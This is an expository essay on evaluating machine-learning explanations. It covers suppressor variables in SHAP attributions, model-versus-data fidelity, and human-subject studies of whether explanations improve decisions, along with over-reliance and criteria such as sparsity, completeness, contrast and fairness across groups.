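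| Patient | Marker $x_1$ | Sex $x_2$ | Model's output | SHAP value, marker | SHAP value, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill man | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Healthy man | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ill woman | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy woman | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The explanation of the ill woman's diagnosis attributes all of it to her sex and none to the marker, although women are no more likely than men to have the disease.

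This explanation is excellent by the usual metrics. Replacing the value for sex with the average changes her output from 1 to 0, while replacing the marker changes nothing, so a deletion test confirms the ranking. For every patient, the SHAP values of any set of removed features add up to the exact change in output, so the infidelity is zero. The gradient is $(1,-1)$ everywhere, so its max-sensitivity is also zero. A linear regression trained on a different half of the patients would have the same weights, because only this linear model has zero error.

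Misreading the explanation could cause harm. A clinician who knows that the disease is equally common in both sexes might dismiss a model that never makes a mistake. A hospital might delete sex from the inputs to make the model fairer, even though the model's output has no association with sex. Because ill women and healthy men have the same marker value, 0, the new model would either miss every ill woman or wrongly diagnose every healthy man. Haufe and colleagues raise the same problem for hiring, where a model may put weight on a protected attribute either to exploit it or to remove its influence from other features.

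### Why fidelity tests miss the problem

Real data are messier than this example. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case, in which both features contain Gaussian noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ contains the signal. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

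$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\Bigl(1+\bigl(c\,s_1/s_2\bigr)^2\Bigr)^{-1/2}.$$

It uses $x_2$ whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. With the paper's example values of $s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, the weights are 0.70 for $x_1$ and −0.71 for $x_2$, so the feature with no relation to the outcome has a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the one with all the information about it.

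Wilming and colleagues then derived what popular explainers return for this classifier. The gradient, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero importance. So do counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. Keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, since a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

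The deletion test has the same flaw. With the numbers above, removing the suppressor $x_2$ raises the expected squared error by 0.25, and removing $x_1$ raises it by 1.02. Because removing $x_2$ increases the error, an explainer scores higher on the test for listing it.

A few methods did give the suppressor a score of exactly zero, and all of them use the correlations in the data. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the hospital example, this is 1 for the marker and 0 for sex. The original version of Pattern gives one list of scores for the whole model, but Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions extend it to non-linear models and single predictions.

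From these results they draw a requirement, the *statistical association property*. An explainer has it if a feature receives importance only when that feature is associated with the outcome $y$:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y.$$

Researchers can test for this property by building data in which they know which features are associated with the outcome. In 2021, Wilming and colleagues generated 64-pixel images by adding together a class signal, a distractor and random noise, with the distractor and noise equally sharing the weight not given to the signal. They trained linear classifiers on the images and scored each explainer on whether it highlighted only the pixels related to the class. Most of the methods, which included LIME, SHAP and several designed for neural networks, could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors. Haufe and colleagues describe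 later benchmarks that use non-linear image problems, brain scans with artificial lesions, and gender-balanced text. They also cite a controlled study in which explainers favoured visually striking features, even ones absent during training.

However, the property can deny importance to features that together determine the outcome. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is mutated, and each mutation is present in half of the population, independently of the other. Neither gene is associated with the disease on its own, so the property would require an explainer to give both zero, leaving nothing to account for a perfect prediction. This is a serious difficulty because Haufe and colleagues themselves mention complex interactions between genes as something people hope explainers will discover. Applying the property to groups of features would allow the two genes to be given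 importance, but it would also allow this for the marker and sex as a group. In their 2023 paper, Wilming and colleagues call their definition of importance tentative and leave interactions to future work.

### True to the model or true to the data

Correlated features can cause problems even without a suppressor. For example, a lender's model might be $f=x_1$, where $x_1$ is the applicant's income, and ignore $x_2$, the average income in her neighbourhood. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The applicant has a value of 1 on both. To calculate Shapley values, we need the expected output when only some features are known, and there are two common ways to get it.

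The *interventional* approach fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, so knowing the neighbourhood leaves the expected output at 0. The Shapley values are then $(1,0)$. The *observational* approach conditions on what is known. People from her neighbourhood have an expected income of 0.8, so learning $x_2$ first moves the expected output to 0.8, and learning it second does not change the output. Averaging the two orders gives $(0.6,0.4)$, so neighbourhood gets 40% of the credit for a score it did not affect.

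Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call interventional values true to the model and observational values true to the data, and argue that the right choice depends on the application. To make the case for being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loan records to predict default, then reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional values. This result was guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the change in log odds from each reset equals the feature's interventional Shapley value, so no other order can lower the odds faster. Still, it shows that an applicant who acts on observational values might spend years changing something that the model ignores.

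Chen and colleagues base their case for being true to the data on gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped.

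But interventional values did about as well with an Elastic Net, a model that spreads its weights across correlated features. Preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. A scientist who wants to learn about genes may therefore do better to change the model than the explainer.

Observational values could also help an auditor detect that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index, and the observational values still assigned importance to body mass index because it was correlated with features the model used. They acknowledge that a simple check of the correlations could also reveal such dependence.

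An explanation that is true to the data does not solve the suppressor problem. Half of the people with the ill woman's marker value are ill, so knowing only that value leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing only her sex also leaves it at 0, and knowing both brings it to 1. The marker and sex therefore each get an observational value of 0.5. Wilming and colleagues found that observational values credit the suppressor in their Gaussian case too.

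*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two approaches a source of controversy. It also classifies several papers the opposite way from Chen and colleagues.

### An experiment with mildly correlated features

*Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), published in June 2026 on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, tests how much correlation between features matters. Cickovic and Serafino, who work at the Bank but wrote in their own names, generated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features each. The features were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which the post describes as typical of credit and economic data. The outcome was always a linear combination of the features plus noise.

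They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, and applied LIME, SHAP and two other methods to each. They compared the resulting feature rankings with the ranking of the coefficients used to generate the data, and repeated the procedure 500 times. With independent features, the rank correlations were close to 1. With correlated features, the median correlations typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

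Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. Their experiment does not quite show this, because they compared the explanations with the process that generated the data and not with the fitted models. When two features are correlated, a random forest can rely on either and predict almost equally well. If the forest relies on the one that wasn't used to generate the data, an accurate explanation of the forest would score badly in this test.

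For linear regression, the interventional SHAP formula does not include correlations between features, so any misranking would have to come from the fitted weights or from differences in how much the features vary. Comparing the explanations with the regression's weights would have shown whether errors came from the model or from the explanation method.

The experiment is better evidence about how people can use the rankings. Someone who treats a ranking as a guide to the outcome can go badly wrong even when correlations are mild, and in practice will have one dataset, not 500. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, had also controlled each feature's importance in synthetic data, and found that the accuracy of two popular techniques varied. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and reporting importance for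 each group. They consider observational SHAP impractical for routine use because it requires estimating how all the features vary together.

### Watson's ambiguous fidelity

In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (2022), the philosopher David Watson argues that much of this dispute comes from not specifying what explanations should be faithful to. Everyone wants faithful explanations, but they may mean faithful to the model or to the system it models. Watson calls this *ambiguous fidelity*.

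His example is a patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. When Jack asks why, he could be asking about the software or about his body. Suppose the model would not have made the diagnosis if his heart rate were lower. That is a fact about the model, but heart rate may only be a proxy for some hidden biological process, in which case slowing Jack's heart would not treat the disease.

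Watson matches each question with a kind of measure. If Jack suspects that the model misdiagnosed him because of his race, he needs a marginal measure, such as standard SHAP, which ignores the dependence between features. If his doctor trusts the model and hopes to discover a new biological marker, she needs a model of the causal structure and a conditional measure, which tests whether a feature adds information once the others are known. Watson concludes that neither kind of measure is better than the other, because each suits a different question.

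This clears up much of the disagreement, but "the system" is still ambiguous. In the hospital example, sex is not associated with the disease, it helps to predict the disease once the marker is known, and changing it would not make anyone ill or well. A conditional measure captures only the second of these facts. It would therefore assign importance to sex, as standard SHAP does, while the property that Haufe and colleagues propose would rule this out.

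### The reply: report what the model uses

Supporters of fidelity can answer that nothing is wrong with the ill woman's explanation. If a clerk recorded her as a man by mistake, the model's output would go from $0-(-1)=1$ to $0-1=-1$, and she would lose her diagnosis. A developer looking for the cause of that error needs to know that the model uses sex. An explanation that gave sex an importance of zero would not show this.

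Importance based on the data can also make the opposite error, by including features the model never uses. In the lending example, Pattern would give neighbourhood income a covariance of 0.8 with the output, even though the model ignores it. An applicant who asked why the lender refused her would get a wrong answer.

Researchers can answer questions about the outcome without a model or explainer. To find out whether a disease is associated with sex, they can compare how common it is in men and women. To find out whether a treatment works, they can run a randomised trial. Relying on a model adds its errors to their own. If the model has failed to learn a real risk factor, a perfectly faithful explanation will give that factor zero importance.

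Haufe and colleagues object that the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine independent evidence in another, so nobody can interpret a model without knowing its data. That is true, but it can equally be a reason to describe the model and the data separately, since the function $x_1-x_2$ is the same in both datasets and only its role differs.

Benchmarks reflect this disagreement. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models that have explicit formulas, and derives the correct attributions from those formulas, relative to a baseline. By that kind of standard, the correct list for the ill woman is $(0,1)$, but the association standard requires the second number to be 0. The same explanation would therefore get full marks on a benchmark that uses one standard and fail a benchmark that uses the other, without either result being a mistake.

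The reply works as a defence of what fidelity measures, but its supporters can't treat a high fidelity score as permission to read the list as medical knowledge or advice. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended LIME partly because a doctor could look at the highlighted symptoms and decide whether to trust the model. If the list includes a suppressor, comparing it with what she knows about the disease can lead her to reject a good model. The hospital would have to tell her both that the model uses sex to correct the marker and that sex is unrelated to the disease, and only the first is a fact about the model. Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is best for most applications, but they make an exception for scientific discovery.

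Critics of fidelity make concessions too. Haufe and colleagues accept that a correct explanation can be defined in several ways, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses. They regard association with the outcome as necessary for their purposes but not sufficient. Wilming and colleagues add that real suppressors are sometimes at least slightly related to the outcome. If sex were even slightly associated with the disease, zero would no longer be the obvious importance score, and they say it is unclear what number should replace it.

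## The case for judging explanations by what people can do with them

People usually ask for an explanation because they have something to decide. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether to pay off her debt or contest the decision, and a doctor wants to know whether to order a biopsy. If explanations exist to help with such decisions, a good explanation improves them, and fidelity and robustness matter only as far as they lead to better decisions.

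*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) formalizes this view mathematically, but it also has support in philosophy and law. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) holds that assessing an explanation requires considering what the listener already knows and which decisions she faces. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, treats explainability as a means of strengthening human control and human rights, with no value of its own. On this view, lowering an explainer's infidelity from 0.25 to 0.20 achieves nothing until it helps someone make a better decision.

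### Three levels of test

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels (summarised in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In an application-grounded test, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as deciding loan applications. In a human-grounded test, people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. In a functionally grounded test, a computer calculates a score without involving people. Deletion tests, infidelity and max-sensitivity are all functionally grounded.

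Tests with people take time and money, so most researchers in machine learning rely on computed scores. Baer and colleagues point out that this assumes the scores are a reasonable substitute for measuring how much the explanations would help people. Experiments can check that assumption if they clearly measure how much an explanation helped.

### Putting a number on usefulness

Guo and colleagues describe a decision by the possible states of the world, the probability of each, the available actions, and the utility of each action in each state. In their example, a physician decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease has a utility of 1, a biopsy of a healthy patient has a utility of 0, and no biopsy has a utility of 0.5 either way. The best average score that anyone could achieve with information $V$ is

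$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where $a$ is the action, $s$ is the state and $u$ is the utility. This is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how the information relates to the disease. Guo and colleagues use it to define three quantities:

- The *theoretic value* is $R_X-R_\varnothing$, the ideal decision-maker's gain from seeing the patient's features $X$ instead of knowing only how common the disease is.
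- The *human-complementary value* is $R_X-R_{A^H}$, where $A^H$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. It is the part of the possible gain that those decisions do not already capture.
- The *behavioural value* is the difference between real people's average score with the explanation and without it, which researchers can measure by giving the explanation to a random half of the participants.

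Suppose the features divide patients into two groups of equal size, and 70% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. Someone who can't tell the groups apart does best by ordering no biopsies, which scores 0.50. The ideal decision-maker orders biopsies for everyone in the high-risk group and nobody else, and scores $(0.70+0.50)/2=0.60$, so the theoretic value is 0.10. Without the explanation, doctors order biopsies for 60% of the high-risk group and 20% of the other, and score 0.52. An ideal decision-maker who saw only their decisions could do no better, so the most an explanation could add is 0.08. If the explanation leads the doctors to order biopsies for 80% of the high-risk group and 10% of the other, their score rises to 0.56. Its behavioural value is 0.04, half of the possible gain.

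The first two quantities do not depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot improve the ideal decision-maker's decisions, because the explainer calculates it from the features and the prediction, which she already has. An explanation can only help people who are not making full use of the information they have. Researchers should therefore check that there is room for improvement before they recruit anyone to test an explainer.

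The state can be a fact about a patient, but for an auditor it could be whether a lender's model relies on postcode. The choice of state strongly affects whether an explanation needs fidelity to be useful.

### When people have to predict the model

In March 2026, Baer and colleagues published an experiment that varied fidelity while keeping everything else about the explanations the same. They drew jagged curves of 200 points, added a peak or valley 30 points wide to each, and told participants that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. A curve's class depended on whether it had a peak or a valley. The experiment used no trained model, so the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly.

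A heatmap on each curve marked the region that the AI had supposedly used. For one group of participants, it covered the correct 30 points. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with those points. The 200 participants, all with university degrees, practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for another 20. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

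| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues found no significant drop and ruled out a drop of ten percentage points or more. They suggest that the explanations stop helping below some threshold between 100% and 70%.

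This is good evidence that fidelity matters to people, but not that every improvement in a fidelity score does. An explainer whose fidelity rose from 55% to 70% would look much better on a benchmark but would have made little difference to these participants. Even with perfect heatmaps, 28 of 51 people got fewer than 16 of the 20 curves right. Of the 23 who did better, only 12 could name the rule. Some people may have learned to use the heatmap without learning what the AI was doing, although a pattern in an abstract curve is also hard to put into words.

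The experiment tested only one kind of error, a heatmap that is slightly out of place. It also had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the displaced ones misled people or merely failed to help.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues had earlier tested six real explainers on 1,150 crowd workers. Participants studied images with a classifier's predictions and heatmaps explaining them. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without heatmaps, which could have given the answers away. Each explainer's score was its participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

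The results depended heavily on the task. Grad-CAM, an explainer that produces a coarse heatmap from the last layers of the network, scored 1.34 on a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. Participants who had seen Grad-CAM's heatmaps averaged about 82% accuracy, compared with 62% for those who had seen none. On leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, the six explainers scored between 1.05 and 1.13. On a set of everyday images, half of which the classifier got wrong, none scored above 1.00.

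Colin and colleagues found that no fidelity metric predicted which explainers would be useful. The visual complexity of the heatmaps better predicted when explainers would fail. Evaluating one explainer on one task cost about 50 dollars in their experiments, which weakens the argument that human tests cost too much.

### When people have to judge the case

Other experiments ask participants about the case in front of them rather than the model. Guo and colleagues re-analysed two of these. In the first, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of LIME's benefit may therefore not have come from its calculations.

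In the second, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of the explanations changed average accuracy by more than about two points. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people had not already got from the reviews, so researchers could have predicted the result from a pilot study without any explanations.

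In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether an image classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. Some saw heatmaps from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw three similar training images with the same label. The researchers had planned to include SHAP but dropped it after a pilot because its heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

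On everyday images, people who saw the similar images were the most accurate, at 76.1%, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. On photos of dogs, whose breeds most people can't tell apart, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images both made people significantly less accurate. Another group saw heatmaps that marked the most eye-catching object in each image. The program that made these heatmaps didn't use the classifier, so they had no fidelity to it, yet they worked about as well as Grad-CAM.

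Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, asked 62 crowd workers to say whether faces in photographs were angry or happy when most of the pixels were hidden. The visible pixels were those that an explainer had ranked as most important to an emotion classifier. People did best with Guided Backpropagation, worse with layer-wise relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient.

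Guided Backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. Its edge-like maps may explain why it did well here, since the edges of a mouth are very helpful for recognising a smile.

The table compares what happened in four of these experiments when people saw explanations with little or no connection to the model.

| Experiment | Question for participants | Explanation with a weak or no link to the model | Result |
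|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, huskies and wolves | What will the model predict? | Map of eye-catching regions | 0.95, against 1.34 for Grad-CAM |
| Lai and Tan, re-analysed by Guo and colleagues | Is this review deceptive? | Random highlights | 7-point gain, against 10 for LIME |
| Nguyen and colleagues, everyday images | Is this label right? | Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% correct, against 72.6% for Grad-CAM |
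| Biessmann and Refiano | Is this face angry or happy? | Guided Backpropagation | Best of three explainers |

The uninformative map was useless when people had to predict the model. When they had to judge the case themselves, explanations with little or no fidelity did nearly as well as the alternatives, or better. Four experiments with such different materials can't establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that people need information about the model to predict it, while a highlight that draws attention to the right part of a face helps them judge the face whether or not it reflects what the model did.

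### Why weak correlations are hard to interpret

Critics of automatic scores often cite their weak correlation with human performance. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, three automatic scores never correlated above 0.22 with people's accuracy. However, all three measure whether a heatmap overlaps with a box a person drew around the object. They are closer to measures of plausibility than of fidelity, so the result is weak evidence about deletion tests or infidelity. Some combinations of image and explanation may also have had only two viewers, which would make their accuracy figures noisy and pull any correlation towards zero.

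Biessmann and Refiano also used a kind of fidelity test, which measured how well the classifier recognised the emotion from the visible pixels. It gave no consistent ranking of the three explainers and sometimes favoured the gradient, the explainer people did worst with. But the two tests measure different things, because a person may not recognise an emotion from pixels that are enough for a network. Three explainers are also very few for judging a metric, since even an uninformative score would rank them correctly one time in six.

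Real explainers also differ in many ways at once. One with higher fidelity may produce more cluttered heatmaps, and the clutter could cancel out the benefit. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the heatmap's position, and they found an effect. Their result is stronger evidence about whether fidelity matters than the correlations are, though it covers a single artificial task.

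People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring what they can do with them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automatic metrics for counterfactual explanations agreed only weakly with people's ratings, and that combining several metrics did not reliably help. The weak agreement may be due as much to the ratings as to the metrics. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the people with 70% or 55% overlap did little better than guessing as a group, yet about four in ten of them said they understood how the AI worked.

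Most of these experiments also used images and crowd workers. A loan officer reading a list of four numbers has a different task, and she knows far more about loans than a crowd worker knows about dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers, who were experts on explainers but not on the contents of the photographs. The similar images again beat Grad-CAM, by 76.7% to 68.0%.

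An explanation can fail to help even when the explainer isn't at fault. The display may be confusing. When asked for the AI's rule, 23 of Baer and colleagues' participants described only the heatmap and never mentioned the curve. The task may also leave nothing to gain from an explanation, as with the book and beer reviews. Guo and colleagues' first two quantities help to detect that kind of task, but not a confusing display.

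### Persuasion and over-reliance

The most serious objection to judging explanations by their usefulness is that people can benefit from an explanation that misstates the model, as they did with the random highlights. If a model is better than people at spotting deceptive reviews, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their decisions, including highlights that merely make its predictions look well reasoned. A plausible explanation would then score well on a test of decision quality even if it misstated the model.

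There is evidence that explanations persuade in this way. Bansal and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was right. CERRE warns that explanations can make users complacent. The damage may also outlast the explanation. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, cited by Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations left participants worse at the task when they later worked alone.

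Supporters of usefulness can reply that a better test would catch this. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that counts four outcomes separately, according to whether the user trusted the model and whether the model was right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 times out of 100. A user who rejects its answer gives the opposite one. The table shows three invented groups of users.

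| Users see | Accept the model when it is right | Accept it when it is wrong | Correct decisions out of 100 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68 | 88% |
| A persuasive explanation | 90% | 80% | 76 | 82% |
| An explanation that reveals errors | 75% | 20% | 76 | 94% |

Both explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 68 to 76, so they would score equally on a test that measured only this total. The separate counts show that the persuasive one doubled the rate at which people accepted wrong answers. If the model got worse and were right only half the time, and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, users with the persuasive explanation would make 55 correct decisions, fewer than the 65 made by users with no explanation. Users with the other explanation would make about 78.

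Researchers can also add a penalty for over-reliance to Guo and colleagues' utility function. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is three times the penalty for rejecting a right one, the persuasive explanation does more harm than no explanation even at the original accuracy, with a total penalty of 56 compared with 48.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows that such tests are practical. Some of their dog photographs contained tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier, and it mislabelled every altered photograph. Both the heatmaps and the similar images tended to make people accept these wrong labels. The people who saw only the classifier's confidence did best.

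This reply deals with persuasion, but it does not guarantee fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary explainer, whose highlights show only whether the model is right, would score very well on the four outcomes. This is fine if users only have to accept or reject an answer, because the highlights work like a very good confidence score. But a rejected loan applicant needs the content of the explanation to be true, so that she does not try to reduce her debt when the model relied on her postcode.

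A test for a rejected applicant would need to use a question she faces, such as whether the model would approve her if she had no debt. Researchers could show people the explanation, ask them to predict the answer, and then run the model on the changed application to check their predictions. If the model would still reject her without debt, an explanation that attributes the rejection to debt would fail, because it would lead people to predict an approval. Usefulness and fidelity are much harder to separate in a test like this, and researchers don't need to know the correct importance values. However, the test would cover only the changes that the researchers thought to ask about.

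Amengual-Alcover and colleagues would test fidelity first and then test explanations with users, because they consider a user's trust irrelevant if the explanation is wrong about what caused the prediction. This order also makes sense because a computer can rule out a bad explainer before anyone recruits participants. But they note that researchers have criticised the fidelity metrics for real-world models as unreliable, so an explainer that would have helped people could fail the fidelity test and never reach them.

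## The case for a wider set of criteria chosen by purpose

An explanation can be faithful and robust but still unsuited to its purpose. A loan applicant needs a list of features short enough to read. An auditor needs to know that the list omits nothing important and that the lists are as accurate for women as for men. People who want a wider set of criteria still accept fidelity and robustness, but they think that which criteria apply, and how much each one counts, should depend on the explanation's purpose.

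Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced methods for explaining models. One in three evaluated its explanations only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested them on users. Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, the "Co-12", and want a separate score for each. The twelve include fidelity, which they call correctness, and robustness to small input changes, which they call continuity.

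Few evaluations cover all twelve criteria. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, covers correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence, which it measures as agreement between explainers. Coherence in this sense is a doubtful criterion for feature importance, because the gradient and the Shapley values can disagree when both are correct. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, advise that no single metric is enough and that the right choice can depend on the task, the data and the user.

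### What fidelity and robustness can miss

Sparsity, which the Co-12 calls compactness, is how few features the reader has to take in. Dai and colleagues count the features whose importance is above a threshold. As printed, their formula counts only positive values, so it would miss a large negative score for debt unless the tester took absolute values first. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, calculate the share of features needed to reach a given share of the total importance, such as 80%. With importances of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, three of the five features are enough, so the score is 0.6.

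A long list of features can score well on both fidelity and robustness. If a model adds up 200 features with equal weights, a list of 200 equal numbers is accurate and stable, but no applicant could use it. Shortening the list would misrepresent the model, and Dai and colleagues warn that forcing explanations to be equally sparse can reduce fidelity. Munoz and colleagues use their measure to compare models, so an explainer does not get a worse score because the model is complicated.

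Completeness is whether the explanation accounts for the whole prediction. Suppose an applicant's score is 40 points below average, and the bank tells her that debt lowered it by 12 points and income by 5. The bank leaves out another 23 features that lowered it by one point each. The two numbers it gives are exact, their ranking is correct, and they may never change between runs. Infidelity is only 0.92 if the test removes one feature at random, because each omitted feature moves the score by just one point. Yet the explanation covers only 17 of the 40 points. Comparing the sum of the listed contributions with the full difference reveals the gap.

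A correct sum proves little on its own, since an explainer can always get there by adding the shortfall to whichever feature comes last.

Contrast, or contrastivity, is whether an explanation separates one outcome from another. Suppose a bank's model can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a member of staff. For one applicant, income adds 3.0 to the scores for both refusal and referral, while debt adds 1.0 to the score for refusal and 0.2 to the score for referral. The explanations for both outcomes rank income first, and both can be exact and stable. But income cannot be why the model refused her instead of referring her, because it adds the same amount to both scores. Subtracting the contributions for referral from those for refusal gives 0 for income and 0.8 for debt, which shows that debt favoured refusal over referral.

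Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measured contrast between models. They trained five image classifiers, each on a different 80% of the data, and compared pairs of classifiers' explanations of the same image. They expected the two explanations to be further apart when only one classifier was right than when both were. Their score, ReCo, uses the distance threshold that best separates these two kinds of pair. It is the share of pairs below the threshold in which both classifiers were right, plus the share of pairs above it in which only one was, minus 1.

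ReCo has two problems. First, the formula as printed can reward a single extreme case. If both classifiers are right in 90 of 100 pairs, but they disagree on the most distant pair, a cut-off just below that pair gives $90/99+1-1=0.91$, however mixed the other pairs are. Standard balanced accuracy, which Fel and colleagues say they use, would give 0.10 at that cut-off. Second, two models can reason almost identically and still disagree on a borderline case, with one at 51% and the other at 49%, and similar explanations would then be correct.

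Fel and colleagues also measured consistency across models trained on similar data, which is the retraining sense of robustness. Their score, MeGe, uses only pairs in which both classifiers were right and at least one had not seen the image in training. It is

$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\bar{\delta}},$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average distance between the explanations. The distance is 1 minus the absolute rank correlation, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5, but the paper reports scores as low as 0.36. The scores are therefore safer for comparing explainers than for judging one alone.

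To show what fidelity misses, Fel and colleagues damaged their classifiers by adding noise to up to 30% of the layers or mislabelling up to 30% of the training images. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, but fidelity hardly changed. This isn't a flaw in the fidelity metric, because an explanation can accurately describe a bad model. A developer looking for the damage would want an accurate explanation, but someone who wants to learn which features generally identify a panda would also need the MeGe and ReCo scores.

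MeGe scores can also be too high. Fel and colleagues note that some explainers multiply their values by the image's pixels. Since both models get the same image, this alone makes the two explanations look more alike.

### Equal quality across groups

Average scores can hide poor explanations for a minority. If a bank's explanations match the model 95% of the time for nine-tenths of its applicants and 45% of the time for the rest, the overall figure is still 90%. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a diagnostic model wrongly relies on the hospital's name and the patient's postcode. Its explanations show this for men, so doctors use their own judgement. For women, the explanations wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and make more mistakes.

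Nauta and colleagues leave fairness outside their review, so the Co-12 has no separate entry for equal quality across groups. Dai and colleagues measure it by calculating any other metric separately for each group and testing whether the averages differ. They applied six explainers to logistic regressions and neural networks trained on three datasets covering credit, school performance and reoffending. Of 162 comparisons, 30 showed a significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% level. The difference was significant in 11 of 36 comparisons of fidelity on their noise test and in 5 of 36 comparisons of stability under small input changes.

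In half of the settings with any disparity, it appeared in only one metric, so a team that checks stability alone could miss unequal fidelity. But each comparison used five random splits of the same dataset, which can make a small difference look very consistent. For logistic regression, Dai and colleagues also treated the model's weights as the correct importances. SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, so its top five features can differ from the five largest weights without being wrong. If people in one group tend to be further from the average, this mismatch could create an apparent disparity.

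Unequal sparsity is less worrying. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may really use more features for one group, in which case an accurate explanation should be longer.

### Why the task should come first

The idea of choosing criteria by purpose also has mathematical support. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a feature's importance score can tell a user what would happen if that feature changed slightly. An applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help or hurt her. They proved that some explainers can do no better than guessing, under four conditions:

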